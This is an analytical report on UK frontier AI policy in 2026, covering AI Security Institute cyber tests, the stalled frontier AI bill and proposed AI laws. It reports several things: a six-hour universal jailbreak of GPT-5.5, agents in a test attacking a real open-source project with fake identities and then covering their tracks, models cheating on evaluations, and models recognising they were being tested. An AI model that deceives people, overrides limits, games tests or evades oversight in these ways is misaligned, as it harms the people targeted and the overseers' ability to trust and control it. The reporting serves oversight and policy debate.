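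Officials from the Institute and other parts of government gave evidence to that committee in October, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". Narayan had told Parliament the day before the hearing that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The Institute provides a separate assessment, but only of the models those companies let it access.

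### Models' growing ability to hack

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of the trends in two years of testing. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the Institute also tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

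In May 2026 the Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. It also found that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded even the earlier trend.

Individual tasks are a limited guide to real attacks, in which a hacker has to get through many stages in the right order. The Institute therefore built ranges, which simulate whole attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. Both models did worse on another simulation, where the target was a control system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, they got stuck in the ordinary IT network before reaching the control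 system.

The Last Ones contained a route that its designers had put in for the attacker to find, so a model might pass the test by recognising a standard puzzle. The Institute spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the Institute's cyber team, describes the range as a business network with no intentional way in, so an agent has to discover a weakness that its builders left unknowingly.

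| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to completion | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the Institute had not seen before on its ranges. De Zoete wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the results a rapid advance since April.

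This result is not a reliable estimate of the odds of a successful attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The version available to the public also has its safeguards on. There were only twelve attempts, so a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

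I don't think any of these points makes the range a good test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the two newer models never failed. The Institute also can't use Zero Energy to measure how much better the next model is, because a score can't go above 100%.

### How well safeguards hold

Other researchers at the Institute leave a model's safeguards on and try to get past them. The 2025 Trends Report says they had found weaknesses in every system they tested.

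The test of GPT-5.5 is the best documented recent case. The Institute's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how effective the final version was.

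Open-weight models need a different kind of protection, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the Institute reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that someone might undo it by fine-tuning the published model, which means training it further on their own data.

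### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 the Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, the cause was an agent that had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source software project. Staff stopped every run within an hour and then reviewed the whole experiment.

The experiment compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The reviewers counted 19 such actions, which break down as follows:

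| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

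Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to finish a difficult task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The Institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI stressed that these conditions did not reflect ordinary use of its models.

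Misconduct occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about a fifth, but this is not a reliable estimate of its normal rate because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Anthropic and the Institute published follow-up investigations in October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may reflect better training, which would be reassuring, or a greater awareness among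 the newer models that they were being tested.

In September the Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations.

The Institute now requires researchers to justify giving an agent internet access. It said it was also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and it planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The Institute deserves credit for the openness of the report, but it had failed to foresee what agents would do with an open internet connection, even though it advises companies on containing their models.

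### How far to trust the results

A success in one of these tests is much more informative than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins prove that it can break into a network like Zero Energy. Despite its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol might also be able to do so with more time, better tools or a skilled person helping. The Institute found in July 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power agents could use changed both their measured ability and the apparent pace of progress across the field.

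Scores can also be too high because models cheat. The Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so researchers have to read transcripts to check whether a model solved the problem or cheated.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave are harder to trust than tests of what it can do, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 85% of runs of an Institute evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined. In an earlier experiment, an agent confined to the Institute's research platform worked out the name of the organisation and the identity of one of the people running it. Good conduct in a test may therefore mean little, though misconduct is still a warning.

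### Whether a finding has changed a release

The government claims in its factsheet that the Institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". There is good evidence that this work changes products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the Institute got past them.

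Evidence that a finding has stopped or delayed a release is much harder to find, and no public case is clear. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it made that decision itself. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed that conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments. The Institute's Zero Energy results supported the rating months later.

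The Institute found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar hacking abilities, yet OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT while Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group. The decisions differed because each company applied its own judgement. Private warnings may have delayed other models without this becoming known, since a company would have little reason to publicise it.

The tests' effect on government is easier to trace. After the Mythos Preview tests, Narayan called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", and City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury would meet to discuss the danger. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that ministers warned companies directly that same month. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber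 Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about a broader concern, the use of AI to build AI.

The directors gave two examples. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. They concluded that recursive self-improvement was much nearer than it had been a few months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

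They argued that two trends could reinforce each other. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress may accelerate, leaving people less time to assess each new model. People may also become less able to monitor the systems doing the research.

The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They said current techniques had "significant limitations" and saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

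They were much less sure about what would happen next. They believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, potentially causing significant harm, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read that sentence to MPs the next day, including the caveat, when he called for an international agreement.

The Institute's own tests support the claim about present methods fairly well. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger even after its developer's safety training. There is less evidence for the forecast. OpenAI's figure measures how heavily it uses its agents, and Anthropic's measures how much of the work AI leads. Neither measures how much faster the resulting models improve, and people could still be checking the most important decisions. A lack of evidence that safety methods will work on stronger systems also does not show that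 they will fail, though it is a poor basis for building those systems quickly.

If the directors are right, testing before release may come too late. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before offering it to customers, and the Institute has no right to examine it during that time. Eleven days earlier, the business committee had listed controls on training and internal use among the gaps in British policy.

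## What happened to the promised frontier AI bill

Labour first planned a short law for the few companies that build frontier models. In 2025 ministers put it off in favour of a much wider AI bill, and in 2026 they left both out of the King's Speech. Burnham's government wants international agreement before any new national law.

### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted by Rough). The same sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and that pledge has fared better. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said he was proud to be the minister who had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

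Labour's wording on frontier models softened within a fortnight of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, ministers wrote that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" those developing the most powerful models. This left open what the law would contain. Labour was still committed to legislating, but the list of bills that ministers published with the speech did not include one on AI.

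### The narrow bill

In early November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreements on testing were working and that the bill would make them legally binding. He expected to legislate within a year. He also wanted to turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' daily control.

The companies had made their main promises at two summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. At Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. A company that broke either promise would face embarrassment but no penalty.

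Vallance, then the science minister, described the bill more fully to the Lords on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records him committing the government to "new, binding requirements" on a handful of companies. The law would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments and put the Institute on a statutory footing. It would leave hospitals, banks and other users of AI to their existing regulators and focus on "systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today".

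Vallance's reason for legislating was partly commercial. He said business leaders at a recent investment summit had asked for some guidelines because companies lacked the certainty they needed to progress. He promised an "extensive consultation" on the bill with experts from industry, academia and the Lords.

Even then, it was unclear whether the bill would make safety testing mandatory. Asked about this, Vallance said the voluntary model was "the correct one", because it had made large companies want to come to the Institute. But Kyle had said the bill would make the companies' Bletchley agreement binding, and testing before release was the main thing they had agreed to there, so testing would no longer be voluntary. The two ministers may have meant that only the Seoul promises would become law, or they may not yet have agreed on the bill's most important clause.

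Parliament was not pressing ministers to hurry. Tina Stowell, the Conservative peer who opened the debate, had chaired a committee that wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, but she asked ministers to confine any tests to the largest and riskiest ones. She also welcomed the consultation, saying it was better to get regulation right than to rush it.

When several peers asked whether the bill would follow the European Union or the United States, Vallance answered that it was closer to the American approach. He spoke sixteen days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, so he presumably meant Joe Biden's approach. An executive order Biden issued in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

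### Two postponements in 2025

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, but that the newspaper's Labour sources no longer expected it to reach Parliament before the summer. The government gave no public reason for the delay except that it needed more time. It said it was still committed to legislation, was refining its proposals and would consult in due course.

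The Guardian's sources said ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing makes this plausible. Vance had warned foreign governments at the Paris summit that month against tightening the rules on American technology companies, and Starmer was about to visit the White House, hoping to avoid tariffs. Nearly all the companies the bill would have covered were American.

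A senior Labour source told the same newspaper that there were still no firm proposals for the law's contents. Fear of a clash with Trump can't fully explain that, since Labour had already governed for more than six months when he took office. His return gave ministers a strong reason to hold back a bill, but they do not seem to have had one ready to publish by then.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported a second, longer postponement, with Kyle planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would cover both safety and the use of copyrighted material to train AI. The stated reason for waiting was that a single law could address several concerns together. The newspaper again linked the shelving of the original bill to America, reporting that ministers wanted to align with Trump's administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies. The copyright dispute, which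 was then holding up a separate data bill, gave them another reason to wait.

According to the Guardian, the shelved bill would have required companies to give the Institute their models for testing. That would go further than anything Vallance had told the Lords.

SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, noted that the comprehensive bill might not arrive until mid-2026 and that more than 100 MPs and peers had already called for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

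Widening the bill made it much harder to pass. The narrow version concerned a few companies and one government institute, while the wider one would have tied the same safety rules to a dispute between AI developers and the creative industries that ministers could not settle quickly. The wider bill could also have given more MPs and peers a reason to support it, but ministers would first have had to write it.

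By the autumn, Kyle had moved to another department, and ministers were answering questions about a frontier AI law by pointing to existing regulators. This was an unannounced change of policy, because the manifesto had promised binding rules for AI developers, while those regulators mainly oversee AI users.

### The 2026 King's Speech and the end of Starmer's government

The comprehensive bill had been expected in the new session. But the 2026 King's Speech included no AI regulation bill, as John Taylor, an unaffiliated peer, pointed out in a Lords debate on 4 June. The government could still introduce one, but the omission meant that a frontier AI bill was not among ministers' priorities for the session.

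Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, reminded the minister of the 2024 commitment and asked why the government had "dropped" it for a weaker approach, according to Hansard (2026). Lady Alexander of Cleveden, another Labour peer, asked when ministers would launch the consultation on AI regulation that Vallance had promised eighteen months earlier.

Speakers in the debate offered several explanations for the delay. Holmes, the Conservative campaigner for an AI law, said the government justified it by claiming that it was too soon to legislate and that regulation would hinder innovation. He rejected both claims. Alexander, a supporter of the government, thought its "squeamishness" came from a fear of impeding growth and from seeing Europe as a warning, though she didn't claim inside knowledge of its decisions. Other peers welcomed the caution. Toby Young, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic's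 decision to send Mythos Preview to the Institute proved that companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously.

By then the American position had changed. Trump had issued an executive order that week setting up a federal process for vetting powerful new models before release. Alexander described the process as compulsory, while Taylor treated it as voluntary and asked Britain to go one step further. Either way, the White House had accepted that a government might examine a model before its release, which weakened the case for avoiding British rules to stay aligned with Washington. A clash was still possible, because a president who wants US officials to vet American models may still object when another country demands to vet them too.

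In September 2026, after Starmer had left office, the Guardian reported that his ministers had explored making pre-release testing compulsory and that the work had lapsed. If so, the government's public and private positions differed for a second time. It kept telling Parliament that existing regulators should handle most AI, while some ministers considered a power to require testing, which the Institute lacked. But they had only explored the option, and the policy that reached Parliament was still voluntary.

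### Burnham's first four months

Three days after Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) predicted in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that he would find it hard to balance domestic priorities against a sharpening geopolitical contest. He does not seem to have taken office with strong views on AI. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, recalled him saying that others had to persuade him to have a minister for AI at the Cabinet table.

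The summer's incidents with AI agents soon forced his ministers to explain their position on regulation. Narayan published an article about it in The Times in mid-September. He enclosed the article in his reply to Byrne on 23 September as a statement of the government's approach, and denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. Byrne had evidently heard that ministers were discussing a change of policy. In the rest of the reply, Narayan left every option open, including a new law.

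Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported on 22 September that the UK had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before models are released. Signing would have made it harder for Burnham to explain the lack of a bill, though it would not have obliged him to introduce one.

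Narayan preferred to talk about resilience. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported his message at the end of September, during Labour's annual conference. Ministers could pursue this policy while they argued about the rest, because a country can harden its computer systems against attack without placing any duty on the companies that build the models.

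In October, the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). This explanation differs from the fear of Trump that the Guardian's sources described in 2025, and is closer to their complaint that nobody had settled what the bill should contain. It suggests that the government might not have passed a law even with a friendlier White House.

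In his speech at Imperial on 12 October, Narayan gave the most developed version of the government's position. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but ministers would not rely on law alone. He compared AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in them, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued that the factory inspectorate, created in 1833 with four inspectors, made the difference. He concluded that Britain needed expert institutions such as the AI Security Institute as well as laws.

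The history of the factory inspectors, however, is a reason to pass a bill. Parliament created them through the Factory Act 1833, which gave them the power to enter mills and enforce the rules. The Institute has the expertise Narayan admired, but it cannot enter AI companies without their permission.

In a written statement the same day, Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The Institute was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but did not mention a frontier AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the Lords, tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health.

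The negotiations over access may help explain why. Ministers had just persuaded American companies and officials to keep sharing unreleased models, a few weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. They could easily have thought that a bill placing new duties on those companies would put the arrangement at risk. In 2025, the reported worries had instead been about trade, investment and Trump's goodwill.

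### The amendment to the cyber bill

A week after the speech, the government did seek some legal power over AI developers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October to help them understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

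The new clause may reach further than that description suggests. In a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) said it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. These powers would reach developers through the essential services that use their models. If an energy company relies on a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

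Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would bind companies because of who uses their models, rather than how powerful the models are, as Labour's manifesto promised. It could therefore miss a developer that trains an extremely capable system for its own research without supplying any essential service. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham told MPs in November that the cyber bill could carry extra requirements but did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

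### International principles first

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for comprehensive AI legislation. Ministers replied on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as Starmer's government had.

Ten days later Burnham sounded far more worried. He told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months. One recent attack, probably carried out with AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. He also said that people in the AI companies had told him "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

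Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. A British bill could have included two of them. He wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check how companies manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. But he offered the principles as the start of an international conversation that would lead to an agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office announced no AI bill that day. It said Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and had offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation.

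When a committee member asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter reported that the government had no timetable for a bill. Khan said more bluntly that "principles are not laws."

Burnham hopes to reach the agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. A bill that had to wait for that would come more than three years after the manifesto and less than two years before the latest possible date for a general election. Burnham conceded that the technology might force governments to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but he did not say whether Britain would do so by law.

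His business secretary went further on 6 December. In a BBC interview, Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that legislating alone could restrict Britain's access to overseas technology. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, reported the same warning about losing the newest models. Reynolds's point was that Britain has little leverage over companies based elsewhere.

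His argument is hard to reconcile with the October amendment. If Smith described the clause correctly, the government had already asked Parliament for power to require tests from some foreign developers, despite the risk to access. Ministers may think companies will accept testing as a condition of supplying power stations and hospitals, but not as a condition of releasing a model at all. Reynolds, speaking in a television interview, may also have gone beyond what the government has formally decided.

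### Where things stood on 6 December 2026

The government had not introduced the frontier AI bill. Several related measures were at different stages:

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Power to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Exists; unused by mid-October |
| AI provisions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament at the end of November; detailed rules would come later |
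| Statutory footing for the AI Security Institute | Promised in 2024; not delivered |
| A dedicated AI bill after international agreement | Under consideration, with no timetable |
| A British law, passed alone, requiring independent tests of frontier models | Rejected by Reynolds |

The cyber bill was close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, Downing Street was promising another amendment, on whether the rules should cover the government's own services.

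Reynolds's rejection of mandatory testing is the closest thing to a refusal of the 2024 promise, but Labour had promised "binding regulation" without specifying compulsory tests. A bill could instead require companies to report incidents, publish their safety plans or keep to the limits they accepted at Seoul, and his objection does not settle whether ministers would support any of those. The Cabinet Office, which Reynolds does not run, would probably introduce the bill, and Narayan's position there was still that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

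## What the proposed AI laws would require

Ministers have not published a frontier AI bill, so the detailed proposals for an AI law come from parliamentary committees, individual MPs and peers, and outside experts. These proposals differ most over how much AI a law should cover and who should enforce it.

### The main proposals

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* focused on frontier AI and identified ten gaps in British policy. The committee's MPs, who came from three parties, thought voluntary cooperation was not enough. They wanted the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions.

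The committee also described five approaches to regulation:

- targeted laws and rules for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The MPs thought each approach had limits on its own. Criminal penalties, for example, might deter someone from using a model to attack a hospital, but they are little use when nobody intended any harm. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that people had set the tasks in that summer's incidents and the agents alone had decided how to carry them out. A duty on developers would cover such cases, but most developers are American or Chinese, so the committee also wanted a convention. It asked the government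 for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

Two months earlier, another group of MPs and peers, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had focused on the people AI affects. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry of more than a year. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill covering everyone from the developer to the final user, and a new regulator to enforce it. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified.

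Ministers replied six days after the 14 November deadline. Rights groups complained about the missed deadline in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

Chris Holmes has proposed the broadest law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The Lords passed this private member's bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need an AI officer responsible for its safe and fair use. Holmes complained in the June 2026 Lords debate that young people were missing out on job interviews without knowing that AI had rejected them (Hansard).

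Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a much narrower bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban artificial superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating such a system. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, under which a backbencher makes a short speech in favour of a new law.

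Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing" behind it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

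Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* stays closest to the 2024 manifesto. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, wants a new regulator to enforce the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. The regulator would deal only with the largest models.

The table sets the ten gaps beside the present position and the proposals that bear on each most directly.

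| Gap | Position now | What a proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Companies set their own limits | Legal risk tiers, with bans at the top (Joint Committee on Human Rights) |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory testing before release (Ritchie) |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Voluntary | Audits by accredited outsiders (Holmes) |
| Training, internal use and containment | No specific controls | Due diligence during design and development (Joint Committee on Human Rights); a ban on developing superintelligence (Sobel) |
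| Safety evidence before release | No duty to produce it | Prior approval of high-risk systems (Joint Committee on Human Rights) |
| Incident reporting | No general duty for AI incidents | Mandatory reports (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) |
| Power to stop a model | No power specific to frontier models | A regulator able to withdraw systems (Joint Committee on Human Rights) |
| Irreversible release | No special safeguards | Stronger safeguards before publication (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) |
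| Liability and redress | General law | More responsibility for developers (Joint Committee on Human Rights) |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | Stronger protection (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) |

### Which models and which risks

A law aimed at "the handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto needs a test for which companies it covers. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power, and presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can work this out before training ends, so it knows early which rules will apply. But developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

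Parliament could instead base the test on what a model can do, such as break into a defended network on its own. This test is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows the result until the model exists. A sensible bill might use computing power to decide who has to notify the government, and ability to decide who faces the stricter duties.

The human rights committee would sort AI by risk. Rijo reports that the committee's low-risk examples include shopping and planning social events. Sorting by use works well for a product with one purpose, but a frontier model can both plan a social event and attack a computer network, so classifying each use separately would miss the danger in the model. The committee seems to have recognised this problem, because it wanted heavier obligations for higher-risk "AI systems and AI models".

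The top level of its scale is an outright ban, which would cover subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. The committee then extended the ban to "very powerful AI systems", including artificial general intelligence, if they risk widespread and very serious harm. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. The committee's ban could therefore apply earlier than Sobel's, to the kind of system that OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly want to build.

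The proposed ban on very powerful systems is surprising in a report mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress. The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed the text the day after Sobel introduced the bill, with ten members present and Lord Alton in the chair. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), left out this ban but mentioned others and a public consultation on the details.

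The practical problem with both bans is that officials would have to recognise a forbidden system while its developer was still building it, which again means choosing a measurable warning sign.

The first gap on the business committee's list concerns how much risk is acceptable. For industrial hazards, the Health and Safety Executive already treats a one in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate those odds for a chemical plant from decades of records on valves and pipes. Frontier models have no such record, so a probability written into an AI law would be mostly guesswork. Parliament could more easily require particular safeguards once a model has particular abilities.

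### Access and independent checks

An Act requiring companies to give officials access to a model would need detailed terms. The Institute had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. If the Act required only access "before release", a company could comply by handing over the model the evening before. The Act, or rules made under it, would have to specify how long testers get and whether they can switch off the safeguards. The terms would also have to cover later versions, since a company can change a model substantially after launch.

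Ritchie argues that testing the model itself could reduce the total burden of regulation. If Britain wants models to resist jailbreaks, it can require this of the few companies that build them, or of thousands of businesses that use them but lack the expertise and control to comply. Ritchie compares this to cars, where some rules cover driving and others require seatbelts. This is a good answer to ministers who say regulators should deal with AI at the point of use, because those regulators would still do so.

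Testers with access to a model can discover what it does, but not whether the company follows its own safety plan, keeps the model's weights secure or ignored a warning from its staff. Checking those things requires inspecting the company, which is why the business committee listed independent verification as a separate gap. Holmes's bill would require businesses to allow audits by third parties accredited by the AI Authority.

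The committee also saw a commercial opportunity in selling British AI assurance abroad. This could create the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where companies pay the auditors who examine them. Holmes's proposed accreditation of auditors would help only if the Authority were willing to remove those who were too lenient with their clients.

### Training, internal use and evidence before release

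Most of the proposed rules would take effect when a company releases a model. The business committee also wanted controls on training and internal use, and enforceable containment. The Hugging Face break-in shows the need for these measures, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. A containment rule could require a company to keep such agents off the internet and to let an inspector verify this.

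The human rights committee's plan would cover this stage only partly. Developers of high-risk systems would have to carry out due diligence while designing and developing them, by looking for risks to people's rights and dealing with them. But the committee wanted approval to be required before anyone provides or deploys a system, and it is arguable whether a laboratory "deploys" a model by using it for its own research. A drafter who wanted the law to cover the use of AI to build AI would have to include it explicitly.

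Another difficulty is that a British rule on training would be harder to enforce against OpenAI in San Francisco than against Google DeepMind in London.

Under a system of prior approval, a company would have to show that its model was safe enough before releasing it. At present the Institute has to find a danger, and the company can release the model even if the Institute finds one. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office have no power to refuse or pre-approve AI products. At the same parliamentary hearing, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared AI with pharmaceuticals, which can do great good and great damage, and said that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator.

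The comparison with drugs supports having a regulator, but a frontier model would be much harder to approve. Drug trials follow an agreed pattern, and a drug cannot detect that it is being tested, whereas a model may do so and behave differently. As the Institute's directors told Burnham, nobody can yet ensure that a model consistently acts as intended. If the law required proof of that, no frontier model could pass, and licensing would amount to a ban. If the regulator accepted much weaker evidence, its approval might reassure the public more than it should.

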